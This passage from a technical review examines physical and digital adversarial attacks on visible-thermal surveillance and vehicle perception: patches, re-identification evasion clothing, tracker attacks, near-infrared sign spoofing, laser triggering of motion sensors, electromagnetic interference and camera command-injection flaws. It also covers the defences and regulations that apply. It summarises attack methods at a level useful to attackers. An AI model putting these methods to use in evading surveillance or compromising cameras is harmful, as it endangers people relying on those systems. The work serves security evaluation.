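### Does protection against noise stop patches and shifts?

Adversarial training prepares a network for the image changes that it searches through during training. If that search can change each pixel by at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels, it excludes patches and shifts. Suppose a car has a brightness of 180 in the thermal image and the road has a brightness of 80. Shifting the thermal image changes pixels along the car's edges by 100, which is 25 times the limit. A patch changes relatively few pixels, but by similarly large amounts. The training might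 still help against these attacks by making the network rely on features that are harder to disrupt, but this has to be tested.

The CamoShift paper reports the closest thing to such a test. Adversarial training lowered the strict success rate against YOLOv8 from 78.4% to 52.1%, while two methods that clean up the image or its features left it above 73%. The main paper doesn't specify which attacks the training used, so the improvement may not come from small-noise training.

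That test also did not use the strongest available attack. The undefended rate of 78.4% matches that of the patch optimized against COMO, while optimizing against YOLOv8 itself raised the rate to 88.86%. The paper reports no attack designed to beat the defended network. Adversarially trained detectors have appeared safe under such conditions before, then failed when researchers redesigned the attack, as in the tests of visible-light clothing.

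*PAIF* and *A2RNet* report no tests with patches or shifted objects, and Li, He and colleagues tried AP-PCO only on networks with their officially released settings. A good PGD score is therefore not evidence of protection against either. Training that moves single objects in one image would address CamoShift more directly. The specialized drone detector lost only 6 points, which suggests that networks can learn to tolerate real shifts, but the shifts in its test images were accidental, not chosen by an attacker.

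## Following a person across visible and infrared cameras

Surveillance software can also link separate sightings of the same person. Re-identification searches the recordings of several cameras for other images of someone, while tracking follows one target through a video. With both kinds of camera, an investigator can use an infrared image of a suspect taken at night to search daytime colour recordings for the same person. An attacker can defeat such a search by preventing the software from matching the two sightings, even if a detector still finds the person in both.

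### Ranking people by distance

The investigator searches with a picture called the query, and the stored pictures are called the gallery. A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, which works like a position in space. During training, the network learns to place pictures of the same person close together, whether they are visible or infrared. To run a search, the software sorts the gallery by distance from the query.

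Infrared images have no colour, so the network needs features that appear in both kinds of image. According to *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (Su, Li and Gong, 2024), some networks convert the visible images to greyscale before comparing them, but most learn a common feature space directly.

In this invented example, each image's position has only two numbers. The query is a visible image of Anna, which the attack moves from (1.0, 2.0) to (3.4, 5.2). The gallery holds four infrared images.

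| Gallery image | Position | Distance before | Rank before | Distance after | Rank after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna, first image | (1.3, 2.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Ben | (1.6, 2.8) | 1.0 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Anna, second image | (1.9, 3.2) | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Carla | (4.0, 6.0) | 5.0 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 |

Researchers mostly report rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the first result shows the right person. They also report mean average precision, which is higher when all of a person's images appear near the top. Before the attack, Anna's images are in first and third place, so the precision at those places is 1/1 and 2/3, an average of 0.83. Afterwards they are in second and fourth place, and the average of 1/2 and 2/4 is 0.50. The search now counts as a failure in rank-1 accuracy, although an investigator who looked at the second result would still find her.

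### One perturbation for two kinds of image

Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first study of attacks on visible-infrared re-identification in *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification*. Their attack, CMPS, adds the same faint noise pattern to every query, the picture an investigator searches with, and changes each brightness value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack is purely digital and alters only the query, so the attacker needs access to that picture.

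A noise pattern made for visible images relies on whatever changes their features most, including colour, so it may hardly change the features of an infrared image. Optimizing the pattern again on infrared images can undo some of its effect on visible ones.

CMPS therefore alternates between the two. For a batch of visible images, it tries to reduce

$$L = \max\big(\lVert C_{other} - f\rVert^2 - \lVert C_{own} - f\rVert^2 + \rho,\; 0\big)$$

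where $f$ is the position of the altered query, $C_{own}$ is the average position of the same person's infrared images, $C_{other}$ is the average position of another person's images, and $\rho$ is a margin of 0.5. If the squared distances are 0.2 to the right person and 1.1 to the wrong one, $L$ is 1.4. It reaches zero once the wrong person is closer by at least 0.5. (The published update adds the gradient of $L$, which would improve the matching, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

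The next step does the same for infrared images. It starts from the pattern that the visible step produced and carries over part of that step's direction. The software also turns about a fifth of the images grey, which favours changes that work without colour.

The table gives rank-1 accuracy in percent for AGW, a widely used re-identification network. The infrared images are near-infrared in SYSU-MM01 and thermal in RegDB. Col.+Del. is an earlier universal attack that the researchers optimized on one kind of image and then on the other.

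| Attack | SYSU-MM01, visible query | SYSU-MM01, infrared query | RegDB, visible query | RegDB, thermal query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.50 | 54.17 | 70.05 | 70.49 |
| PGD | 39.14 | 43.68 | 62.14 | 63.71 |
| Col.+Del. | 3.23 | 4.12 | 5.12 | 4.92 |
| CMPS | 1.11 | 1.31 | 2.29 | 1.93 |

The SYSU-MM01 test has 95 people, so picking one at random would be right about 1% of the time. CMPS reduced AGW's accuracy to roughly that level. The search direction in the first column is uncertain because Gong and colleagues also write that the test queries in this dataset come from the infrared cameras.

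Coupling the two kinds of image accounted for little of the drop in accuracy under CMPS. The universal attack that CMPS builds on had already lowered rank-1 accuracy to 5.09% for infrared queries on SYSU-MM01 and 5.53% for thermal queries on RegDB. The alternating steps and the grey images together lowered it by only another 4 points. PGD performed poorly mainly because the researchers used its standard form, which attacks classification, whereas re-identification compares distances.

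CMPS also works against networks it was not optimized for. A pattern made for AGW lowered the mAP of another network, DDAG, from 53.02% to 3.41% on SYSU-MM01, nearly as far as a pattern made for DDAG itself (1.84%). In a test with three other networks, the success rate was about 98% on the network used to make the pattern and 77.5% to 88.3% on the other two. An outside attacker may not know whether a site's system compares images of one kind, matches across kinds or combines several. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an attack for all three types of system, with training specific to each kind of image.

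### Clothing that breaks the match

Su and colleagues moved from altering pictures to altering clothes. Their method, Edge-Attack, targets outlines, the most obvious feature that visible and infrared images share. A generator network produces a pattern whose edges make the visible image of a person differ from the infrared one. The method needs no access to the re-identification network.

In digital tests, the pattern lowered the rank-1 accuracy of DEEN, the strongest of four networks, from 74.70% to 1.45% on SYSU-MM01 and from 91.10% to 1.59% in visible-to-thermal searches on RegDB. When the researchers used patches without edge information, AGW still scored 44.57% on SYSU-MM01, close to its normal 47.50%, so covering part of the person was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

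For the physical test, three people wore camouflage-style clothes printed with the patterns. AGW searched for them in a gallery of 20 people, 14 of them from SYSU-MM01, with 20 tests per person in each direction. In ordinary clothes, the right person came first in 70% to 85% of tests and was always in the top five. In the patterned clothes, the right person never came first and was in the top five in only 5% to 15% of tests. Random guessing would put the right person first in 5% of tests and in the top five in 25%, so the patterned clothes pushed the wearer down the list.

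The test did not compare the optimized pattern with ordinary camouflage. Re-identification relies heavily on clothing, so a bold new outfit might cause much of this drop without any optimization. It is also unclear from the description whether the infrared camera was near-infrared or thermal. The network had trained on thermal images, but the borrowed gallery images were near-infrared. The difference matters because a printed pattern can show up in near-infrared but is barely visible to a thermal camera.

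Defences for re-identification have mostly dealt with visible images. Gong and colleagues and Su and colleagues leave defences against their attacks to future work. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method. Re-identification networks have no classifier when in use, which weakens ordinary adversarial training, so the method trains against attacks on the distances used to match images. It aims to work for people and attack types that were absent from training, and the researchers report that it clearly outperforms earlier defences. A site that searches across visible and infrared cameras would still have to test it with attacks like CMPS.

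### Why a tracker does not recover

A tracker starts from a box around the target in the first frame. It stores that part of the image as a template, then compares the template with a search area in each later frame and puts the new box where the match is strongest. The search area is usually centred on the previous box, which saves computing time but lets an error in one frame carry over to the next.

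Suppose a person is 50 pixels wide and the search area is 200 pixels wide. If an attack pushes the tracker's box 20 pixels further off target in each frame, the error reaches 140 pixels after seven frames, which is less than a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second. The person is now completely outside the search area, which extends only 100 pixels from its centre. Even if the attack stops, the tracker keeps searching in the wrong place unless the person walks back into the search area or another program restarts the search. A detector that examines the whole image would find the person again in the next clean frame.

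A visible-thermal tracker can compensate for damage to one image by using the other. *ACAttack* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore attacks the two in turn. It estimates which camera currently contributes more of the information the two share, weakens that one, and then repeats the estimate. Another part of the optimization makes the tracker worse at following the target over successive frames. The abstract reports effective attacks in digital and physical tests but gives no success rates.

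*Cross-Modal Stealth* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack by the same group. Its patch pairs a printed picture for the visible camera with a heat-reflecting shape for the thermal one. The optimizer pushes the predicted box away from the target's true centre and moves the point where the template best matches the search area. The group attached the patches to real objects, filmed them with a two-lens camera, and also ran digital tests on two visible-thermal datasets, RGBT234 and LasHeR. In this design, the print could interfere with the outline of the thermal layer. ACAttack gives both layers the same outline to reduce such interference, according to its abstract.

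In the digital version of *Cross-Modal Stealth*, the patch appears only from the second frame, so the tracker's template shows the target without it, which favours the attacker. If someone were already wearing the patch when an operator selected them, the template would include it, and a distinctive pattern might even make them easier to follow.

*Patch-based Adversarial Example Generation Method for Multi-spectral Object Tracking* describes another patch for visible and infrared images. Against the tracker SiamMask, the patch succeeded in 65.95% of cases by day and 65.85% at night. Its best reported success rate against another tracker, SiamRPN, was 75.95%.

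### A defence that mostly stops random noise

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking*, propose a defence called SFPT. A vision-language model describes the scene, for example as a man in a dark shirt on a crossing. The tracker learns to use this description to correct its image features, on the theory that faint noise changes pixels more than descriptions. SFPT also estimates how badly the features are disturbed and relies more on the text when the disturbance is strong.

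The table shows success scores on LasHeR, which summarize how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. All the disturbances are digital, with a strength of 4/255. Without a disturbance, the ordinary tracker scores 55.1.

| Disturbance | Ordinary tracker | With SFPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 44.1 | 55.0 |
| IoU Attack, a black-box attack on trackers | 29.5 | 43.3 |
| PGD | 21.3 | 30.2 |

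The abstract's claim of performance comparable to clean conditions at this strength holds for random noise but not for PGD, under which the defended tracker keeps little more than half of the clean score. The paper's main robustness table also seems to present noise results as a test against adversarial interference. Its scores for attacks on both the template and the search image are identical to those for Gaussian noise on all three datasets that can be compared. The defence does help against real attacks, by 9 to 14 points in these two cases, but the main table is little use for judging how much.

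Wang and colleagues also do not describe an adaptive attack against the text features. A description such as "a man in a dark shirt" could fit several people in a crowd, so it may not help the tracker choose between them.

### Losing a suspect or flagging a stranger

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) separates evasion, in which a person avoids correct recognition, from impersonation, in which the system recognizes them as a specific other person. According to Su and colleagues, the first physical attack on visible-light re-identification, in 2019, could be used for either. CMPS and Edge-Attack are evasion attacks. Evasion can also harm bystanders, because the system ranks possible matches and will put someone else first if it doesn't put the right person there.

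The effect of the attack depends on the maximum distance at which the software reports a match. In the invented ranking, with a limit of 0.8, the software returns only Anna's first image before the attack and nobody afterwards. The system has lost Anna, but nobody else is affected. With a limit of 1.2, the software returns Carla after the attack. The records then show Anna's movements as Carla's, and if a guard or the police act on the result, they stop an innocent person. The higher limit also makes the software return Ben even before the attack.

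Wrong matches are common even without an attacker. On SYSU-MM01, AGW ranked the wrong person first in more than half of searches, and DEEN did so in about a quarter. When the software searches for one person among many, most of its matches can be wrong. If 10,000 people pass a station's cameras, one of them is wanted, and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, it flags about ten innocent people. Even if it always finds the wanted person, only about one in eleven of the people it flags is the right one.

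CMPS could concentrate the harm on a few people. Gong and colleagues write that their noise pushes the features of different people towards a common region, so anyone whose gallery images lie near that region might come first in many unrelated searches. The paper does not show whether this happened, because it reports how often the right person came first but not who took their place.

Tracking scores have the same gap, because they count both a box that has drifted onto an empty wall and one that has settled on another pedestrian as misses. An operator can see that the tracker has lost its target when the box is on a wall. When the box is on another pedestrian, the operator may follow that person without noticing the switch.

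## Invisible light, interference and software flaws in the camera itself

An attacker can also target the camera itself. A missing optical filter, a crude motion sensor, radio interference or a bug in the camera's web server can each make a system vulnerable, even if its detector resists every known patch. Of the attacks below, only the near-infrared one needs a pattern tuned against a neural network.

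### Near-infrared light on traffic signs

Ordinary camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, so many cameras have a filter that blocks it. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025, accepted for NDSS 2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues write that carmakers often leave the filter out because it adds cost and because cameras that record near-infrared work better in the dark and detect lane markings more easily. They name the Tesla Model 3 and sensing systems from Mobileye and Mercedes as examples.

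In the attack, a lamp projects a pattern of near-infrared squares onto a road sign. The sign looks normal to a driver, but the camera records the lit squares as brighter and redder, because its red pixels respond most strongly. Zimmer and colleagues model the change in each colour channel $c$ as

$$I'_c = I_c + \rho_c\, I_{red}$$

where $I_c$ is the brightness without the lamp, $I_{red}$ is the red channel's brightness and $\rho_c$ is a measured factor. Suppose a grey area has a brightness of 100 in all three channels, and the factors are 0.6 for red and 0.2 for green and blue. The camera then records 160, 120 and 120, which is pink. The factors shrink in brighter surroundings, where the lamp contributes a smaller share of the light.

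The attacker uses a random search to choose which squares to light. The search needs only the network's confidence scores, and it keeps a change if the scores move in the desired direction. The attacker can therefore choose which wrong answer the network gives, for example by making it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. According to Zimmer and colleagues, earlier infrared attacks could not do this reliably without an expensive projector.

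The researchers tested two camera modules without filters, one from Raspberry Pi and one from Leopard Imaging. They ran the images through networks trained on public datasets and did not test any carmaker's software. The table gives success rates in percent for the Raspberry Pi camera outdoors, with ten patterns for each goal.

| Goal | Camera standing still | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
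| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Any wrong sign | 100 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Sign not detected | 100 | 79.8 | 85.7 |

Near-infrared light without a pattern did not change the network's answer, so the pattern caused the errors. The differences between the rows mean little. Causing any error should be easier than causing a particular one, yet attacks aimed at any error succeeded less often from the moving car, probably because each goal used a different sign. The still-camera figures also come from only ten patterns each, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. Nine of ten patterns worked on the Leopard Imaging camera, which the researchers tested only indoors and for one goal.

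The attack works less well in bright daylight. The light on the sign averaged about 1,000 lux in these tests, half the level at which NHTSA's daylight braking tests begin. In a simulation with German signs, the attack made the network read other speed limits as the lowest one in 92% of cases at 2,000 lux but only 41% at 4,000 lux. Direct sunlight is many times brighter than 4,000 lux. The danger is therefore greatest at dusk, at night, under heavy cloud and in places such as car parks. Headlights had no significant effect on the results.

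Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need access to the network in the car, because patterns made for one network also work on others. In their simulated tests, 56% to 77% of patterns made for one sign-reading network also worked on another. But those tests counted any misreading as a success, so they don't show that an attacker could choose how an unknown network misreads a sign.

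Adding a thermal camera would hardly help. It would not pick up the pattern, but a sign's lettering often has nearly the same temperature as its background, which makes it hard to read in a thermal image. A car could check the sign against a map of speed limits if the map is up to date. Even then, Zimmer and colleagues expect that the car would probably brake if the sign seemed to show a much lower limit than the map.

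### A filter, or software that counts shapes

An infrared filter removes the pattern completely but worsens night vision. Zimmer and colleagues consider this loss too great and propose a software check instead. The projected squares add edges to the sign, so the check uses Segment Anything, a general network that divides an image into separate shapes, and flags any sign with too many shapes.

They score the check by the F1 score, which combines the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of its warnings:

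$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With a stationary camera, the F1 score was 99%, and about 2% of attacks got through. From a moving car, where some signs were small and distant, the score fell to 85% and 25.3% of attacks got through. The check wrongly flagged about 16 of the 476 normal images from the car, or 3.4%.

Even 85% is optimistic for normal driving, because attacked images made up 71% of the moving test. If one sign image in 1,000 were attacked, the check would correctly flag about 75 of every 100,000 images and wrongly flag about 3,360, so only about 2% of its warnings would be real. A car could not brake for every warning, but it could wait for a clearer view or consult a map.

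The researchers also chose the limit on the number of shapes using the same images they used to report their results. The best limit for the moving car was less than half the best limit for still images, so a working system would need a rule for choosing which limit to use. They report no adaptive attack, in which the search would also try to keep the number of shapes low.

Zimmer and colleagues compare the new check's 25.3% with results for other defences, but the 25.3% comes from real drives and the other results come from simulated images. On those images, smoothing and adversarial training let through 62% to 68% of attacks. The researchers reported the attack and the proposed check to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi.

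### False motion for sleeping cameras

Many wireless security cameras stay asleep to save battery power until a passive infrared (PIR) sensor wakes them. This sensor responds to heat, but it is not a thermal camera and produces no image. Its heat-sensitive element has two halves, and a lens directs heat from neighbouring zones of the room onto one half or the other. A person who walks from one zone to the next makes the halves produce different voltages, $V_+$ and $V_-$. The sensor reports motion if

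$$|V_+ - V_-| > V_0$$

where $V_0$ is a fixed threshold. If the whole room warms up evenly, both voltages change by about the same amount and the difference stays small. The result is only a yes or a no, which tells the visible camera whether to start recording.

*PhantomMotion* (He, Huang and Fang, 2026) showed that a laser can trigger a passive infrared (PIR) sensor by warming a small spot on a surface within the sensor's range. In a bench test of one sensor, the warm spot produced 10 to 12 millivolts and a walking person produced 9 to 14. A thermal camera would show only a small warm dot, which a person detector would be unlikely to report, but the PIR sensor cannot distinguish the dot from a person.

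The attacker can tell whether the trick worked without joining the camera's network. When the camera wakes and sends video, its Wi-Fi traffic rises sharply, and the attacker can measure that rise even though the traffic is encrypted.

He and colleagues tested 15 cameras, from brands including Arlo, Ring and Google Nest, and three alarm systems. They triggered each device on all 100 attempts, in an average of 12.8 seconds. Twelve volunteers with no experience of detecting cameras then made 100 attempts each and also succeeded every time.

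The method keeps trying new spots until the device responds, so an attempt can hardly fail if any suitable surface is within range. The short time is therefore better evidence of how easy the attack is than the perfect score. All the devices had their factory settings, and most of the tests took place in a single living room.

Besides causing false alarms, the method would let a burglar find out whether a place has a working camera without walking into view. A hotel guest could use it to look for a hidden camera.

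The effect on the battery is more serious, because a camera with a flat battery cannot record a real intruder. Constant triggering emptied the 15 cameras in 5.2 to 15.7 hours, although their makers advertise battery lives of 20 days to two years. The advertised figures assume normal use, so a busy street would also shorten them. However, when He and colleagues measured six of the cameras in the same front yard without the attack, all six still had at least 97% of their charge after 16.5 hours.

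### Checking the trigger against the video

He and colleagues suggest confirming motion with a different kind of sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, or with the video itself. They tested a simple video check on one Ring camera by measuring how much each frame differed from the one before. During the false motion, the frames changed about as little as in an empty scene. Large real movements stood out, but small ones overlapped with both false motion and empty scenes, so a strict threshold would also reject some real people.

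If a system reports a person only when video confirms what the heat sensor detected, it will not report anyone the visible camera cannot record, such as a person in the dark or outside the frame. One Ring floodlight camera has a motion sensor that covers 270 degrees and a lens that covers 140, so its video misses almost half of the area where it can detect heat.

The check also saves little power, because the camera has to wake up before it can compare frames. The camera could avoid sending the video, but the attacker could still keep waking it. Limiting how often the sensor can wake the camera would protect the battery but leave gaps in which a real intruder could pass.

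### Radio interference with the sensor

The wires in a camera can act as antennas. A strong radio signal can induce a voltage in them, which the electronics may process as part of the image. An attacker can cause this without touching the camera. Unlike a heat source that disturbs calibration, the transmitter does not have to be in the camera's view.

The evidence that electromagnetic interference can disrupt thermal cameras comes from only one conference paper, *Intentional electromagnetic interference attack against infrared thermal imaging sensor* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). According to a summary by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the attack caused numerical errors in the data that the sensor transmits and interruptions that stopped the transmission altogether. Their summary does not give the number of devices tested, the success rate, the effect on a detector or a fix. The result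 therefore supports the claim that a thermal sensor can have this weakness, but not an estimate of how many cameras have it or how precisely an attacker could control the image.

Research on visible cameras has gone further. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues attacked image transmission in eight off-the-shelf camera systems and could control the position, width and number of the resulting glitches. In *GhostShot* (2025), Ren, Jiang and colleagues inserted whole greyscale or coloured images into cameras with CCD sensors, which are common in scientific and professional equipment. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that such attacks produced coloured bands in images from CMOS sensors, the usual type in phones and cars, and caused significant errors in object detectors that received those images.

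These results do not show that an attacker could make a false pedestrian appear in a thermal image. Bolometers and photodiodes need different electronics, and results may not carry over even between similar devices. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) describe existing studies of deliberate interference as often highly device-specific and not compared enough with one another.

An attacker who cannot control what the thermal images show could still do harm by interrupting them. Without these images, a fused detector can miss most pedestrians at night.

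The right defense depends on where the interference enters. If it changes digital data on a cable, the receiver can use a checksum, a number calculated from the original data, to find and discard the damaged frames. This prevents false images, but the missing frames still interrupt the video. If the interference enters before the camera digitizes the signal, the checksum is calculated from the false image, so the receiver doesn't detect the change. The attack in *Rainbow Artifacts* avoids conventional integrity checks this way. Shielding the wires could reduce both problems, though it would need testing on the finished camera.

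### Security holes in networked cameras

Many networked cameras contain a small web server through which the owner changes settings. In a command injection, the server passes text from an attacker's request to the camera's operating system without checking it properly, and the operating system runs part of the text as a command. The attacker can then control the camera remotely without knowing anything about its detector.

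Two well-documented cases have CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue.

| | FLIR AX8 | Hikvision |
|---|---|---|
| Number | CVE-2022-37061 | CVE-2021-36260 |
| Type of flaw | Command injection | Command injection |
| Access gained | Full control (root) | Full control (root) |
| Severity, out of 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Affected products | All AX8 cameras with firmware up to 1.46.16 | Many cameras and recorders, including thermal models |
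| Repair | Firmware 1.49.16, January 2023 | New firmware, September 2021 |
| Exploitation on record | December 2022 | January 2022 |

The AX8 is an industrial product with a thermal and a visible camera in one housing. According to Kenna Security's *February Vuln of the Month*, it monitors the temperature of electronic and mechanical equipment. An attacker who took over the camera could therefore hide an overheating machine.

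MITRE's *CVE-2022-37061* (2022) gives 18 August 2022 as the publication date and attributes the statement about the repair to the manufacturer. inTheWild's *CVE-2022-37061* (2022) lists an exploit from the same day and a report of active attacks on 21 December. Attackers thus had more than four months before the repaired firmware came out. The security service FortiGuard links the flaw to Zerobot, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Its page still lists no repair, so an owner who relied on it could leave a camera vulnerable even though a repair exists.

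Several later entries describe other flaws in the same old firmware. MITRE's *CVE-2022-37062* covers one that exposes usernames and scrambled passwords. *CVE-2022-4364* (2022), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, and *CVE-2025-5695 Detail* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), each describe a further command injection flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-6266* covers a flaw that lets an attacker upload files without proper restrictions.

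The 2025 dates are misleading because firmware 1.49.16 also fixes CVE-2025-5695, so the fix had been available for more than two years when the entry appeared. The number of entries is a good indication of how risky it is to leave an AX8 without updates, but it reveals little about the security of an updated one.

The Hikvision flaw affected far more products. Hikvision's *SECURITY NOTIFICATION* (2021) lists ordinary cameras, fixed and movable thermal cameras, and network recorders, but does not identify which thermal models also have a visible camera. An attacker needs access to the device's network unless the owner has connected the device directly to the internet. The security firm Rapid7 confirms that the attack requires no login. It counted about 3 million Hikvision devices reachable from the internet, though only some were vulnerable models.

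Hikvision learned of the flaw in June 2021 and released fixes in September, according to Security Affairs. The researcher who found it reported that firmware going back to 2016 was vulnerable and that the camera's log would not record an attack. On 10 January 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited, according to the vulnerability database GCVE.

Hikvision kept revising its list of affected versions, as late as 31 December 2021 according to Rapid7, so an owner who checked the list in September could have wrongly concluded that a camera did not need the update.

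### Two sensors in one housing

A visible-thermal camera in a single housing usually has one processor, one operating system and one network connection. An attacker with root access therefore controls both images and can freeze them, replace them or switch off the alarm. Comparing the two images may not reveal the attack, because the attacker can replay visible and thermal recordings of the same empty yard from the same earlier night, which would match each other.

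The choice of fusion method makes no difference, because every detector behind the camera receives the false images. Even two independent detectors would report an empty yard, because the recording shows one.

Putting the visible and infrared sensors in separate devices helps only if the devices also differ in other ways, such as their firmware and network. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one device in a given year. If both sensors are in one device, the chance of losing both is 5%. If they are in two devices with unrelated weaknesses, it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if the two devices run the same faulty firmware on the same network, an attack that works on one will probably work on the other, and the chance is again close to 5%.

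Separate cameras may also send their images to one recorder. Hikvision's list includes recorders, and an attacker who controls one may be able to alter or delete the video from every connected camera. A detector that receives images directly from the cameras would still work, but the evidence could be lost.

The records for the AX8 and Hikvision cameras show how much access an attacker could gain and that attackers used the flaws, but they do not document anyone replaying matching visible and thermal images. FortiGuard describes Zerobot as a tool for flooding other computers with traffic, so its operators probably wanted the cameras' processors and network connections rather than the images, though another intruder with the same access could have a different aim.

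## What a security evaluation should cover

Researchers have tested most visible-thermal attacks on detectors they downloaded or trained themselves. A product combines the detector with other software, such as object tracking and rules for when to brake, so a buyer needs to know whether an attack still works against the whole system. The best evidence on this comes from related research on traffic-sign recognition with ordinary colour cameras.

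### Published attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 and got a very different result.

The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use printed patches to hide a sign. They optimized each patch against two public detectors and then tried it unchanged on the cars, so the experiment tested only whether the attacks transfer. Two of the cars recognize stop signs and three recognize speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. The researchers tested each combination three times.

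The patch hid the sign every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research detectors in the original papers. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are unlikely to explain the difference, because under the original papers' test conditions the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5% to 98.7%, close to the published rates or higher.

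Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. One came from the attack with the lowest published transfer rate (18.9%), while the attack with the highest (89.8%) failed on every car. Published rates therefore don't even show which attack is most dangerous to a particular car.

The tests leave out an attacker who owns the same car model and tunes the patch on it. Tuning would be slow, because each approach yields only a yes or no. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours for 42 runs, or about 20 an hour. At that rate, trying the roughly 6,000 candidate shapes in the search that produced the unified visible-thermal patch would take about 300 hours.

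All the runs took place at 5 miles an hour in bright sunshine. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory of signs explains much of the difference. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, while an attack that makes it detect a fake sign has to work only once.

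Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to recognize the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$. The chances of success over the whole approach are

$$P_{hide} = x^m \qquad P_{invent} = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

If an attack works half the time and has five chances, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and inventing in 97%. Wang and colleagues use a version of this formula in which $x$ varies with distance. They applied it to the three hiding attacks, using results from the research detectors on which those attacks were designed. Average success rates were 47.5% to 87.1% per frame, but only 5.2% to 45.1% per approach.

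The formula assumes the chances are independent, which is doubtful. On the real cars, each combination worked in either all three runs or none, so success seems to depend mostly on the match between patch and detector. If misses tend to occur together, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts, and making a fake one appear is harder.

Memory also can't be the whole explanation. All six patches tried on the one car that did not keep the sign in memory failed, while the only car that the patches fooled was one that did keep it. Differences between the cars' detectors may matter more, but the manufacturers keep their software closed.

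A car's software cannot keep a pedestrian's position in memory as it does a traffic sign's, because the pedestrian moves. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. The low success rate for hiding signs is therefore weak evidence that production cars would resist attacks that hide people. A surveillance system at a guarded site is closer to the traffic-sign case if a single detection sets off an alarm that stays on until someone checks it.

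### The missing product test

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a complete commercial visible-thermal system. Bhupathiraju and colleagues came closest by using commercial thermal cameras, but they ran research detectors on the images and did not test automatic braking. Zhu and colleagues filmed their clothing with a phone and a separate thermal camera. The laser attack on battery-powered security cameras involved finished products, but the heat sensors in those cameras do not produce images.

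The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should measure robustness on the combined sensors, because an attack's success against a visible camera alone may be weak evidence of how it would affect a fused system. The traffic-sign results support extending these tests to the system's final decision.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. These include the members of the European Union, where it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024, but not the United States. A carmaker must run a certified cybersecurity management system and show that it has assessed and handled the risks to each vehicle type. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors but does not name thermal cameras or sensor fusion.

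ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes how to carry out a security assessment. Engineers identify what needs protection, trace the ways an attacker could reach it, and rate the potential harm and the difficulty of the attack. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm from a system that works as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as glare on a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, and would be a natural place to address a detector's over-reliance on one camera.

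*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026), a survey of heat-related attacks, places limits of perception under ISO 21448 and deliberate manipulation of a thermal camera under a cybersecurity assessment, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. The same fault can fall under either standard, depending on its cause. For example, if a pedestrian vanishes from the thermal image, ISO 21448 applies when the cause is a passing lorry's exhaust, and ISO/SAE 21434 applies when someone has put a heater at the roadside to hide the pedestrian. A carmaker with separate safety and security teams should therefore give both teams the same test results.

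Aaryan and Zhou offer their suggestions as ways to use the standards and do not claim that the texts already list such attacks.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and its examples of attacks include inputs designed to make a model fail, but it doesn't mention any type of sensor. The article does not apply directly to cars, which fall under separate EU vehicle law, but it covers uses such as remote biometric identification. The requirements for those uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so operators should check which date now applies.

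None of the five documents sets a specific test for a visible-thermal pair or a maximum success rate for attacks on one, so the carmaker or site operator and whoever reviews their work have to choose the tests.

### Attacker access and goals

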